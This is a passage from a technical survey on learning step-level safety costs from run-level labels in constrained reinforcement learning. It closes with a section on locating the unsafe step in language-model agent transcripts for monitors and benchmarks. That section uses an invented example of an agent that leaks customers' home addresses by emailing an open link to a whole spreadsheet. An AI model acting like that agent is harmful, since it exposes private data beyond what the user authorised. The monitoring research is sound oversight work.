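The opposite mistake, treating a dangerous state as safe, corrects itself because the policy keeps visiting that state and collecting unsafe labels there. Chirra and colleagues cited this asymmetry and forgetting as reasons why a small buffer of labels made their policies too cautious.

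The experiment does not separate the two causes. In the robot's case, a buffer of the latest 100 runs would soon contain only the corridor route. It would have no evidence against the wet floor or for the ramp, so forgetting alone could lead to too little caution as easily as too much. The asymmetry better explains why the error was towards caution.

A larger buffer is an easy precaution, but it only preserves existing evidence. That includes the unsafe runs of early policies, which count against Dock and Goal. The buffer keeps the 20 old crossings, but also the 45 that outweigh them.

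### Raising the limit

The simplest correction is to leave the learned costs alone and raise the limit to offset the excess. If the excess were known to be $B$, a limit of $d + B$ on the learned cost would still keep the true cost within $d$. Since $B$ isn't known in advance, Chirra and colleagues add a constant $\delta$ to the limit and tune it. They tested this on Car Circle, where RLSF had earned only 65% of the true-cost policy's reward, and performance improved with every increase in $\delta$ that they tried. This is direct evidence that over-penalisation was limiting the policy's performance. Raising the limit is also one of the few corrections tested on this exact problem.

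The guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is no larger than the excess, and the excess differs between policies. In the data with 60 unsafe runs, Dock and Goal add exactly 2 to every run that reaches the goal, so raising the limit by 2 cancels their effect. The ramp is harder to correct for because only some policies cross it.

In the original data, raising the limit from 0 to 1 would allow the safe route over the ramp. It would also allow a robot to cross the wet floor in half of its runs and take the corridor in the other half. This mixture has an average learned cost of 1 and an average true cost of 0.5. If the wet floor is the quickest way to the goal, a policy trained to maximise reward may well choose the mixture.

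Li and colleagues tested shifting the limit in the other direction, to compensate for a cost model that underestimates danger. In their Goal task, with a true limit of 20, they trained with limits of 18, 15 and 10. The true cost fell, but the balance of reward and safety was worse than with their own method, which changes the learned costs instead. They also point out that a person who labels runs may have a limit in mind that the researcher does not know and so cannot shift. RLSF avoids this problem only because it requires the user to supply the limit.

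### Lowering the cut-off

Changing the cut-off affects states individually, so it can remove the blame from the ramp without lowering the penalty on the wet floor. The table shows how lowering the cut-off from RLSF's one half to 0.1 would affect both sets of 100 runs. A run counts as flagged if it contains at least one blamed state.

| Cut-off | 45 unsafe runs: blamed states | Runs flagged | 60 unsafe runs: blamed states | Runs flagged |
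|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ramp, Wet floor | 65 | Dock, Ramp, Wet floor, Goal | 100 |
| 0.1 | Wet floor | 45 | Wet floor | 60 |

The lower cut-off also allows longer segments. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the lower cut-off would clear a typical safe state in segments of up to 230 steps instead of 69.

A low cut-off leaves less room for mistakes by the labeller. If the labeller wrongly marked 5 of the 45 wet-floor runs safe, the wet floor's $p$ would be 0.11, and a cut-off of 0.1 would clear it. With a cut-off of one half, the wet floor would still be blamed after 22 such mistakes. A network's estimates are also imprecise, and an error of 0.1 can decide the verdict when the cut-off is near zero, though it hardly matters when the cut-off is near one half.

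The number of flagged runs may help choose the cut-off when single states have no labels. Under the any-unsafe-state rule, the share of flagged runs should equal the share the labeller marked unsafe. With a cut-off of 0.5, RLSF flags 65 runs when only 45 are unsafe, so the cut-off is too high. With a cut-off of 0.1, the two numbers match in both datasets.

Li and colleagues use the same comparison to adjust their model during training. Their loss pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a margin, and with each batch of new labels they change the margin to bring the predicted violation rate closer to the observed one. In their Goal task, the stage that includes this adjustment lowered the true cost from 22.7 to 18.5, below the limit of 20. The stage also added new labels, so the adjustment may account for only part of the reduction.

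Matching the rates can't settle every case. If the data contained only the 45 wet-floor runs and the 35 corridor runs, a model that blamed both the ramp and the wet floor would flag exactly the 45 unsafe runs. The rates would agree even though the model still blamed the ramp. Using the match to set RLSF's cut-off is a borrowed idea, and its effect on a trained policy is unknown because Chirra and colleagues define the learned cost with a cut-off of one half throughout.

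### Treating unsafe segments as unlabelled

RLSF mislabels some safe states as unsafe but never the reverse, and positive-unlabelled learning deals with this kind of data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods that learn from some known positive examples and a remainder that could be either positive or negative. In medical records, for example, a diagnosis shows that a patient has a disease, but the absence of one does not show that the patient is healthy. For RLSF, "positive" has to mean safe, the reverse of its meaning in multiple-instance learning, so states in safe segments are known positives and states in unsafe segments are unlabelled.

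Most of these methods assume that every positive example has the same chance $c$ of carrying a label. A model trained to treat unlabelled examples as negative, as RLSF's classifier is, then learns $c$ times the true probability. Dividing its output by $c$ corrects this and is equivalent to lowering the cut-off from one half to $c/2$. Here $c$ is the share of all states that are in safe segments divided by the share that are truly safe. The second share is usually unknown, but it is close to 1 if violations are rare.

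| Data | Share in safe runs | Share truly safe | $c$ | Cut-off $c/2$ | Blamed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 unsafe runs | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.310 | Ramp ($p = 0.308$), Wet floor |
| 60 unsafe runs | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.235 | Ramp ($p = 0.200$), Wet floor |

The correction clears Dock and Goal in the second dataset. As long as more than half of all visited states are truly safe, it clears any state that every run visits once, even if most labels are unsafe. But it still blames the ramp in both datasets, narrowly in the first, because the ramp breaks the assumption. A safe visit to Hall always gets a safe label, while a safe visit to Ramp gets one only 31% of the time in the first dataset and 20% in the second.

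Other methods build the correction into the loss. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) traces this approach to work from 2014 and 2015 that showed how to estimate the loss on negative examples without having any. In terms of safety labels, with $\alpha$ for the share of states that are truly safe, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[-\log(1-p)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe seg.}}[-\log(1-p)].$$

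The first term treats every state as unsafe, and the second subtracts the share of that loss that belongs to safe states. The second term estimates this share from safe segments, so it again relies on safe states being equally common in both kinds of segment. On the robot's first dataset, the combined loss gives Ramp a $p$ of 0.497, the same near miss as before. For Corridor and Hall, the second term subtracts more than the first contains, so the total loss can fall without limit, which a usable version has to prevent.

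Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, drop the assumption of a constant $c$. They give each positive example its own chance of carrying a label, called its propensity score, and use these scores to correct the loss. With the right scores, this would clear the ramp of blame. The right scores are hard to find because the ramp's score depends on how often the wet floor comes next, and using that fact requires knowing that the wet floor is to blame.

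Segment labels offer a way out that ordinary positive-unlabelled data lack. Under the any-unsafe-state rule, a safe state gets a safe label exactly when all the other states in its segment are safe. If the model treats states as independent, its propensity score in that segment is therefore

$$e_t = \prod_{s \ne t} p_s.$$

This product already appears in the gradient of the exact likelihood, and maximizing that likelihood in effect estimates the propensity scores and the costs together. Researchers who want to correct the noise in RLSF's labels may therefore do better to return to the exact likelihood, with the precautions against vanishing gradients, than to add a general-purpose correction to the surrogate.

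*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) allows the known positives to differ from the hidden ones in any way, provided that the negatives have the same distribution in the training and test data and that the share of positives in each is known. Allowing the positives to differ suits safety data, because innocent states near a violation often differ from the states in safe runs. The assumption about negatives fits poorly, however, because a policy that learns to avoid one hazard may encounter others, so the unsafe states change during training.

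### Blaming only what looks unlike the safe data

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, tested positive-unlabelled learning on a closely related robotics problem. They had expert demonstrations, in which every state was safe, and runs in which a learned policy earned more reward than the expert. The policy had probably earned the extra reward by entering a forbidden state, but the data didn't show which one. They reject the assumption of a constant $c$ as unrealistic, because it would require the expert and the policy to visit the permitted states about equally often.

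The method first measures how far each state in the policy's runs is from the nearest demonstrated states, and marks a state as forbidden only if the average distance is above a threshold. It then trains a classifier on the demonstrated and marked states. If a state in a suspicious run is close to the demonstrations, the method leaves it unlabeled, whereas RLSF would label it unsafe. The method keeps the marked states from earlier rounds, so it does not lose them when the policy learns to avoid them. It recovered constraints more accurately than the other methods in four environments.

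With segment labels, the safe segments could replace the demonstrations. After a single safe crossing, the ramp would be at distance zero from the safe data, and only the wet floor would stand out. The drawback is the distance threshold, which Peng and Billard admit is tricky to choose. If it is too low, the method marks nearly everything that the safe data don't contain, and if it is too high, the method misses violations that closely resemble safe behaviour, such as driving slightly over a speed limit.

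Unsafe labels could help in choosing the threshold, since a threshold that leaves an unsafe segment with no marked state is too high. Peng and Billard could not use this check because they only suspected that their policy's runs were unsafe. Their experiments show that the two steps work with demonstrations, but the extension to segment labels is untested.

### Collecting safe segments that contain the suspect

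All these corrections reinterpret existing labels. More informative labels would address the cause of false blame, which for the ramp means adding safe segments that include it. Chirra and colleagues expect false blame to diminish with more data or shorter segments, but more data helps only if it changes the proportion of safe to unsafe segments that contain the innocent state.

The easiest source of extra safe labels is the set of unsafe runs already collected. Suppose the labeller goes back to 13 of the 45 unsafe runs, labels only the first half of each (Dock and Ramp), and finds all 13 halves safe. This moves 13 appearances of the ramp from unsafe to safe. The ramp then has 33 safe appearances and 32 unsafe ones, so RLSF classifies it as safe. The second halves need no new label, because each must contain the violation. In the dataset with 60 unsafe runs, 23 such labels are needed to get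 the ramp classified as safe. This method would not help Goal, which always comes after the wet floor in an unsafe run, so the labeller would have to judge that last step separately.

To do this, the researcher has to know which states to suspect. A $p$ somewhat below one half is a useful sign, because a truly unsafe state should have a $p$ close to zero if the labels are accurate. Chirra and colleagues tested a related idea, entropy sampling, which requests labels for the runs where the classifier is least certain. It did better than choosing runs at random, but worse than their own method, which favours unfamiliar states. They compared the trained policies, but not how many innocent states each method cleared. They also labelled whole new runs instead of returning to parts of old ones.

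If the recordings contain no safe behaviour around the suspected state, someone has to produce it, for example by having the robot cross the ramp and continue into the hall. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot it means deliberately entering a state that the model rates as dangerous and that may really be dangerous.

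## Checking the learned costs, and training a policy without them

Suppose a cost function wrongly treats the ramp as unsafe and the wet floor as safe. Of the delivery robot's 100 runs, it flags the 65 that cross the ramp. This matches the labels on all 45 unsafe runs and on the 35 safe runs through the corridor, so its accuracy is 80%. If only 5 safe runs had crossed the ramp and 50 had taken the corridor, its accuracy would be 95%. Testing on held-out runs would not reveal the mistake, because those runs follow the same three routes.

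Before policy training began, TraCeS correctly predicted 89% to 97% of the labels on held-out trajectories, depending on the task. Accuracies in this range are common. Low and colleagues give these figures only for reference and do not treat them as the main indicator of safety.

A safe final policy can hide the same mistake. A robot trained with this cost function avoids the ramp and always takes the corridor, so it never reaches the wet floor and its true cost is zero on every run. But if someone later opens a door between the corridor and the wet floor, the learned costs won't keep the robot from going through it.

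### A small audit set

The most direct check is to have a person mark states sampled from recorded runs as safe or unsafe, then compare these judgments with the learned costs. The two error rates that matter are the false-blame rate, which is the share of safe states that the cost function penalises, and the missed-blame rate, which is the share of unsafe states that it does not penalise.

The table gives both rates for four cost functions on the robot's 100 runs, which contain 400 states.

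| Blamed states | Run labels correct | States correct | False blame | Missed blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor (the truth) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ramp and Wet floor (RLSF) | 80% | 84% | 18% | 0% |
| Ramp | 80% | 73% | 18% | 100% |
| None | 55% | 89% | 0% | 100% |

Run labels cannot distinguish RLSF's cautious mistake from the dangerous one, since both score 80%. A single accuracy figure for states is also misleading, because only 45 of the 400 states are unsafe. A cost function that labels every state safe gets 89% of them right, more than RLSF.

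When violations are rare, measuring the missed-blame rate requires auditing many steps. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the researcher needs to check about 60 unsafe states and find no misses. If one step in a hundred is unsafe, that takes about 6,000 random steps. Under the any-unsafe-state rule, unsafe states occur only in unsafe segments, so the researcher can audit only those. In unsafe segments of ten steps, about one state in ten is unsafe, so about 570 states would be enough. The 60 unsafe states should come from separate violations, because neighbouring steps of one long violation are nearly the same observation.

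The sample should also include runs from early policies, because the current policy avoids the states that the cost function blames.

### Where TraCeS puts the blame

TraCeS assigns costs on a continuous scale, so Low and colleagues could not count how many states it classified correctly. They instead measured how concentrated the learned costs are, using the simulator's true costs as a reference. One ratio divides the average learned cost of steps with zero true cost by the average over the whole trajectory. The other divides the average learned cost in a five-step window, some distance from the point where the total cost crosses the limit, by the same trajectory average. If the model spread cost evenly across the trajectory, both ratios would be 1.

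In the earlier four-step example, TraCeS gave costs of 0.02, 0.01, 2.27 and 0.05. If only the step with 2.27 was truly costly, the learned cost of the three zero-cost steps averages 0.05 times the mean over all four steps, and that of the costly step is 3.9 times the mean.

In the experiments, the ratio was below 1 for zero-cost steps and mostly well above 1 near the crossing. The peaks are more impressive on Walker2d and Ant, where labels came every 20 steps, than on BallRun and CarRun, where they came every five. With labels 20 steps apart, a peak within five steps is sharper than the labels from any one run could make it.

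Steps with no true cost can receive much of the blame even when the ratio is below 1. If 950 of 1,000 steps have no true cost and the ratio is 0.5, those steps receive 47.5% of the total blame. This percentage is the ratio multiplied by the share of steps with no true cost, and it is easier to interpret than the ratio.

Neither ratio detects missed blame. In the earlier example of a run with 40 costly steps and a limit of 25, a model that assigns all its cost to the 26th costly step gets a perfect zero-cost ratio of 0 and a peak in the right place. The missed-blame rate would show that the other 39 costly steps have no learned cost.

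### Learned costs plotted against true costs

Chirra and colleagues plotted RLSF's learned costs alongside the true costs for two tasks and concluded that learned and true costs correlate strongly. RLSF slightly overestimated the costs in Point Circle. In Point Goal, where every step had its own label, the learned costs closely matched the true ones once there was enough data.

Such a plot makes a general tendency to overestimate easy to see, but the correlation can be strong even when the learned cost of one state is badly wrong. Over the robot's 100 runs, RLSF's total costs have a correlation of 0.92 with the true totals, even though RLSF wrongly penalizes every crossing of the ramp. The plot also requires the true cost function, which is not available in a real application, so an audit set has to be used instead.

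### Probe trajectories

An audit set drawn from recorded runs cannot separate two states that always occur together. A researcher who suspects the ramp rather than the wet floor can construct short trajectories that contain one but not the other, and evaluate the cost function on them without running a real robot.

| Probe | True cost | Learned cost if Ramp and Wet floor are blamed | Learned cost if only Ramp is blamed |
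|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp, Hall | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor, Wet floor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ramp, Wet floor | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A run from the ramp into the hall reveals the false blame, and a run from the corridor onto the wet floor reveals the missed hazard, which none of the recorded runs would have revealed. Raff and Holt's test with a movable decoy works on the same principle.

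A model with memory can attribute an unsafe label to the order of events. Two probes with the same states in opposite orders, such as washing the gripper before picking up the salad and washing it after, can show whether the model has learned the ordering rule.

Probes test only what someone already suspects. They also have to look realistic. If a researcher splices two recordings together and the robot's position jumps at the join, a neural network may react to the jump instead of the ramp.

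### Reusing the costs on another robot

Chirra and colleagues trained Doggo with Point's learned costs and no new feedback. This is a useful check because a new robot visits different states from the old one, so it can run into errors in the costs that the first policy had learned to avoid. The table adds the reported uncertainty over three seeds to the averages given earlier.

| Doggo's task | Measure | True costs | Costs learned on Point |
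|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| Circle | Steps in violation | 0.63% ± 0.09 | 0.18% ± 0.05 |
| Goal | Reward | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| Goal | Total cost (limit 40) | 40.9 ± 4.8 | 37.3 ± 6.8 |

On Circle, both differences are larger than the uncertainty and suggest excess caution. On Goal, neither difference is larger than the uncertainty, so the lower reward may be due to chance. The experiment shows that the learned costs describe the task well enough to train a policy for a robot with a different body, which is a stronger result than training a safe policy for the original robot.

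Transfer is less useful for finding out what went wrong. A low reward could come from false blame, from an input that the cost function lacks, or from a robot that is hard to control. Transfer can also miss errors tied to the surroundings. A cost function that treats a green sign as evidence of safety will do so for any robot in the same warehouse.

### A small study with a human annotator

Chirra and colleagues simulated all their feedback and name experiments with people as a next step. Low and colleagues used a human annotator in their HalfCheetah study, who looked only for falls. They switched off the task reward, so the robot could learn to stay upright only from the learned safety signal. Each method learned from 100 labelled runs for each of three seeds. The annotator then judged ten new runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them.

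The published averages and standard deviations fit only one set of counts, which the last column gives.

| Method | Runs without a fall | Standard deviation | Successes out of ten, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 | 9, 6, 5 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Cost-and-threshold baseline | 33.3% | 26.2 | 7, 2, 1 |

TraCeS succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and RLSF in 15. Two equally good methods would differ by five or more successes about a quarter of the time even if all 30 runs were independent, and runs that share a seed are not independent. The results are therefore encouraging for learning from a person's labels, but they are weak evidence that TraCeS is the better method. The study also measured only the final policies, so it doesn't show whether the learned costs peaked when the robot lost its balance.

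### Imitating good runs and avoiding bad ones

These checks would be unnecessary if a policy could learn from the labels without a cost for each state. In one sense this is easy, because the policy can copy only the safe runs. If the delivery robot copies its 55 safe runs, it takes the ramp 20 times in 55, always continues into the hall, and never touches the wet floor. Nobody has to decide whether the ramp was to blame.

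Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, consider an evaluator that flags every run that violates the constraint. They prove that a policy is safe if it reproduces the unflagged runs in their original proportions and never produces a flagged one, even though the cost function is unknown. They note that such a policy may not exist. In their tests, plain copying earned the highest rewards on two navigation tasks but broke the constraint on both.

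Their algorithm, SIM, therefore works with states instead of whole runs. Besides the good runs, which combine a high reward with an acceptable cost, it collects bad runs, whose reward is too low or whose cost is over the limit. SIM compares how often each state occurs in the bad runs ($\rho_B$), the good runs ($\rho_G$) and the current policy's runs ($\rho_\pi$), each as a share of all steps in that set. At its optimum, the score of a state is

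$$K(s) = \frac{\rho_B(s)}{\rho_B(s) + \tfrac12\rho_G(s) + \tfrac12\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

The aim is to steer the policy towards states with a low score. (The published update rule has the sign reversed, which matters to anyone implementing it.)

This brings back the credit assignment problem. If all 55 safe runs count as good and the policy still produces the original mix of routes, the wet floor scores 0.82, Dock and Goal score 0.5, and the hall and corridor score 0. The ramp scores 0.66, so SIM discourages it too. Unlike RLSF, SIM leaves Dock and Goal neutral however many runs are unsafe, because it compares shares within each set rather than raw counts.

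The score is also a poor substitute for a cost. A slow but safe run counts as bad, so a state may have a high $K$ only because it is common in slow runs. Because the formula includes the current policy, a state's score also changes as the policy does.

When Hoang and colleagues used the true costs to sort runs, SIM earned more reward than four other constrained methods on six navigation and pushing tasks while staying within the cost limit of 18. But they started from a policy that PPO-Lagrangian had already trained with those costs, at a looser limit of 28. A researcher who has only labels cannot train a starting policy this way.

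That may explain much of SIM's poor results in Chirra and colleagues' comparison. On Point Circle, SIM broke the constraint on 35% of steps when it had only labels. Its best run with known costs broke it on 0.4% of steps and earned about twice the reward. Hoang and colleagues themselves warn that SIM fails when good runs are hard to produce.

### Training the policy directly on segment labels

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) removes the cost function. Its method, PreSa, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, learns from a fixed set of recorded segments. People or a script compare pairs of segments by how well the agent did its task, and separately label each segment safe or unsafe.

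PreSa first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to copy all the recorded behaviour. It then scores each segment $\sigma$ by how much more probable the new policy $\pi$ makes the recorded actions. With the action $a_t$ written separately from the situation $s_t$, the score is

$$\psi(\sigma) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \Pr(\text{safe label}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\psi(\sigma)-z)}},$$

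where $z$ is the average score of all segments and $\beta$ is a constant. The policy itself thus acts as the classifier. Training fits the preferences as well as possible while keeping the average probability of the correct safety label above a threshold $\delta$, usually 0.9 or 0.95.

For an unsafe segment, each training step pushes down the log-probability of every recorded action by the same amount, much as RLSF copies labels. But the push fades once the segment's total score is low, and one very improbable action is enough to make it low. In the robot's case, the policy can fit the unsafe labels by avoiding the turn from the ramp to the wet floor, and the 20 safe crossings support taking the ramp.

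Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 tasks with 10,000 scripted pairs of segments per task. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average normalised reward and cost, and a cost of at most 1 is within the limit. The last column shows the number of tasks within the limit. Safe RLHF, a method first developed for language models, learns a reward model and a cost model before training the policy. The decision transformer predicts actions from a target reward and cost.

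| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer, true rewards and costs | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| Copying safe runs, chosen by true costs | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| Copying safe segments | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |
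| PreSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 |

PreSa stayed within the cost limit far more often than Safe RLHF, usually with lower reward. Its SafetyGym average was over the limit because of a few large failures, including costs of 5.9 on Hopper and 4.1 on HalfCheetah. Copying the safe segments did better on both tasks, with higher rewards and lower costs (0.64 and 0.54).

The results do not show whether learning a cost per state is a mistake, because the comparison leaves out RLSF and TraCeS. Those methods also collect new runs during training, while PreSa uses only recorded ones.

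On BulletGym, 2,000 labeled pairs seem to be enough. They gave an average cost of 0.84, almost the same as 10,000 pairs, while 100 pairs gave 2.01. Longer segments did not raise the cost. Across the seven tasks tested, the average was 1.05 with 32-step segments, 0.91 with 64 steps and 0.90 with 128. Wrong safety labels did more harm. With 20% of them flipped, one of four tasks went over the cost limit, and with 30% flipped, two did.

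A second experiment used human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Labellers gave task preferences, safety labels and overall preferences in separate passes to reduce the influence of one judgment on the next. Human evaluators then rated ten runs per method across three seeds without knowing which method had produced each run.

| Training | Intersection: safe runs | U-turn: safe runs | Average |
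|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| Overall preferences only | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 63% |

PreSa also did best on task completion. Its lead of eight percentage points over training on overall preferences suggests that a separate safety label adds information, though the difference is small for so few runs.

### What is lost without a cost function

PreSa's policy does provide a number for each step, the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. But the preferences shape this number as much as the safety labels do, so a low value may mean that an action was dangerous or just slow. The researcher cannot use an audit set to tell which, and has no cut-off to lower if the policy avoids the ramp for no good reason. The researcher can still put the robot at the ramp and watch what it does, but has to change the data or the training settings and retrain to correct the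 behaviour.

Training without a separate cost function limits reuse even more. The costs learned on Point could be used to train Doggo because they depended on boundaries and obstacles. A policy for Point only assigns probabilities to Point's movements, which don't apply to a four-legged robot. With a separate cost function, a researcher can also monitor other policies while they run, and can train with a stricter limit on total cost without collecting new labels. In PreSa, the labels already contain the limit. Raising $\delta$ makes the policy more cautious (on DroneCircle, going from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54), but $\delta$ is a target for classifying segments and does not translate into a permitted number of violations.

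For one robot that will stay in one building, it may be reasonable to accept these losses in order to skip a training stage that can go wrong. The cost function is worth learning and auditing if the layout may change or another robot may take over the route, even when a policy trained without it performs just as well.

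## Locating the unsafe step in language-model transcripts

A language model that works as an agent leaves a transcript, which contains the user's messages, the model's replies, its calls to tools such as email, and the results of those calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a supplier next month's delivery dates, and the agent does the following:

1. It reads the request.
2. It opens a spreadsheet that contains the delivery dates and the customers' home addresses.
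3. It writes a plan to share the whole file.
4. It creates a link that anyone can open.
5. It emails the link to the supplier.
6. It reports that the supplier has the dates.

Reviewers who label whole transcripts usually follow the any-unsafe-state rule, under which a single unsafe state makes the transcript unsafe. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, counts a transcript as safe only if every step meets the safety criterion. *AgentDoG* (2026) counts a transcript as unsafe if the agent carries out any unsafe action. If the agent reads a malicious instruction and refuses it, the transcript is still safe under this rule, even though it contains dangerous text.

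Two transcripts rarely contain the same step after the same history, whereas the delivery robot crossed the same ramp in 65 runs. Counting how often a step appears in safe and unsafe transcripts is therefore useless here, and a detector has to generalise from what the steps mean. Context also matters more than it did for the robot. The task required the spreadsheet, an open link is harmless for most files, and the supplier was the right recipient. The harm came from the combination, so the "state" has to include the transcript so far.

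People and language models can read text, which gives it a large advantage over sensor readings. If a step never appears in a safe transcript, the labels alone cannot show that it is safe, but a reader may see that the task required it. However, readers judge steps by their own idea of what is unsafe, which may differ from the labeller's.

### Which step to mark

*StepSafe* (2026) distinguishes three moments in an unsafe transcript: the first visible sign of trouble, the violation itself, and the last action that could still be prevented. In the example, these could be steps 3, 4 and 5. A monitor should start asking the user for confirmation at the first sign and should stop the agent once the violation occurs.

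*DreamGuard* (2026) marks only the earliest action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard. That rules out step 3, which is only a plan. The choice between steps 4 and 5 depends on whether an open link is a hazard before anyone has received it, so two annotators who agree on what happened could still mark different steps.

Both projects leave a transcript out of their timing tests if the evidence doesn't support a clear boundary. This is sensible, but it means the timing scores cover only the clearer cases. StepSafe's step labels come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a monitor's score on StepSafe partly measures agreement with that model.

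### Rerunning the agent from each step

One way to get step labels from a final verdict is to cut the transcript after each step, let a model continue from there several times, and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, end badly. The idea comes from Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method for checking solutions to math problems.

The table gives invented results for the spreadsheet example. Each figure is the share of rollouts that leak the addresses.

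| Rollouts start after | Careless model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | 10% | 1% |
| 2. Open the spreadsheet | 60% | 2% |
| 3. Plan to share the file | 90% | 40% |
| 4. Create an open link | 95% | 70% |
| 5. Email the link | 100% | 100% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the first fault in the same transcript falls at step 2 using the careless model's rollouts and at step 4 using the careful model's. Choosing the step with the largest rise from the previous step doesn't solve the problem, because the careless model's largest rise is at step 2, where the agent did nothing wrong.

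Rollouts estimate how likely a run is to end badly from a given point, and that likelihood depends on which policy continues the run. The robot's harmless ramp would score 69%. A cost critic needs this kind of prediction, but using the prediction as the cost itself would penalise the agent for opening a file it needed. Rollouts can also give a real mistake a low score if the model usually corrects it later. This is a bigger problem in mathematics than for leaks, because no later step can undo a leak.

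Jia and colleagues, who trained models to find faulty reasoning steps from final answers, compared their pooling method with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels on the same 7-billion-parameter model. For finding the first error, the average F1 was 27.8 with rollout labels and 40.2 with pooling. For choosing the best of 8 to 64 solutions, average accuracies were almost equal, at 53.8% and 55.2%. This is what we would expect if rollouts measure the chance of reaching a correct answer, which is enough for choosing a solution but not for finding a fault. A method that filters out unreliable rollout labels reached an F1 of only 29.1, so random noise is probably not the main problem.

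The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Its developers wanted to train a detector that checks a chatbot's reply token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), but they had labels only for whole replies. They cut each unsafe reply after every token and had several models continue the text from each cut. A token failed the first test if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline. This test could blame harmless tokens, because some models tend to produce harmful text whatever the last token was, so the developers had a second model judge only the text up to that point. The first token to fail both tests marks the start of the unsafe part. In the spreadsheet example, the second test would probably clear step 2.

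Rollouts also take a lot of computation and setup for agents. Ten rollouts from each step of a 24-step transcript require 240 partial runs, and if the true rate is 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Each run needs a copy of the files, accounts and websites as they were at that step, and the copy must be unable to send real emails.

Replacing a step tests fault more directly than continuing from it. If the agent had planned at step 3 to send only the dates, the leak would probably not have happened. But it also would not have happened if the agent had never opened the spreadsheet, so someone still has to decide which steps were mistakes.

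### Asking a language model for the decisive step

Work on failed tasks combines these two conditions by defining the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for finding this step. It contains 184 records of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Experts spent about 85 hours, or nearly half an hour per record, marking the agent and step responsible. The best automatic method in the original study found the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

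By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 52.7%. The method first maps which steps use information from earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. Finally, a language model compares the candidates and judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed.

In one of their examples, a system of several agents has to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieves the correct table. At step 16, another agent overlooks *Demon Slayer* while comparing the lists, and at step 19 the system answers five instead of six. The failure becomes visible in the final answer, but the method correctly traces it to step 16.

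The table compares this method with simpler ones on Who&When, all using the same language model, GLM-5.2.

| Method | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record and choose a step | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Judge one step at a time | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe (best earlier method with this model) | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
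| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Reading the whole record gets close to the unsafe step almost as often as DeFA does, but it is off by exactly one step in 29% of records. Some of DeFA's advantage may therefore come from choosing correctly between neighbouring steps, or just from keeping track of step numbers. The simpler method may be good enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but a system that assigns penalties automatically would penalize the wrong step in those records.

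On 300 text transcripts from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time, but reading the whole record already found it 69.7% of the time. The benchmark's errors were inserted deliberately and may stand out more than errors an agent makes by itself.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by feeding them into a system that writes reusable instructions for an agent based on its past runs. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than without the diagnoses.

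### A failed task is different from unsafe conduct

Miscounting films makes the task fail but harms nobody. The agent with the spreadsheet completed its task by sending the supplier the dates, but leaked private addresses in the process. The definition of a decisive error doesn't apply to that transcript, because the task didn't fail. A safety version would define the decisive error as the mistaken step that, if corrected, would have prevented the harm. Identifying that step requires knowing what the user had authorised, whereas anyone can check the answer to the film question.

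Dataset labels can obscure the difference between task errors and safety violations. *AgentForesight* (2026) labels 1,114 of its 2,272 transcripts "unsafe", but they come from coding, mathematics and general agent tasks, and the marked step is the one where the task went wrong. Results on such data show how well a method traces errors through a transcript, but are weak evidence of whether it can recognise a privacy breach.

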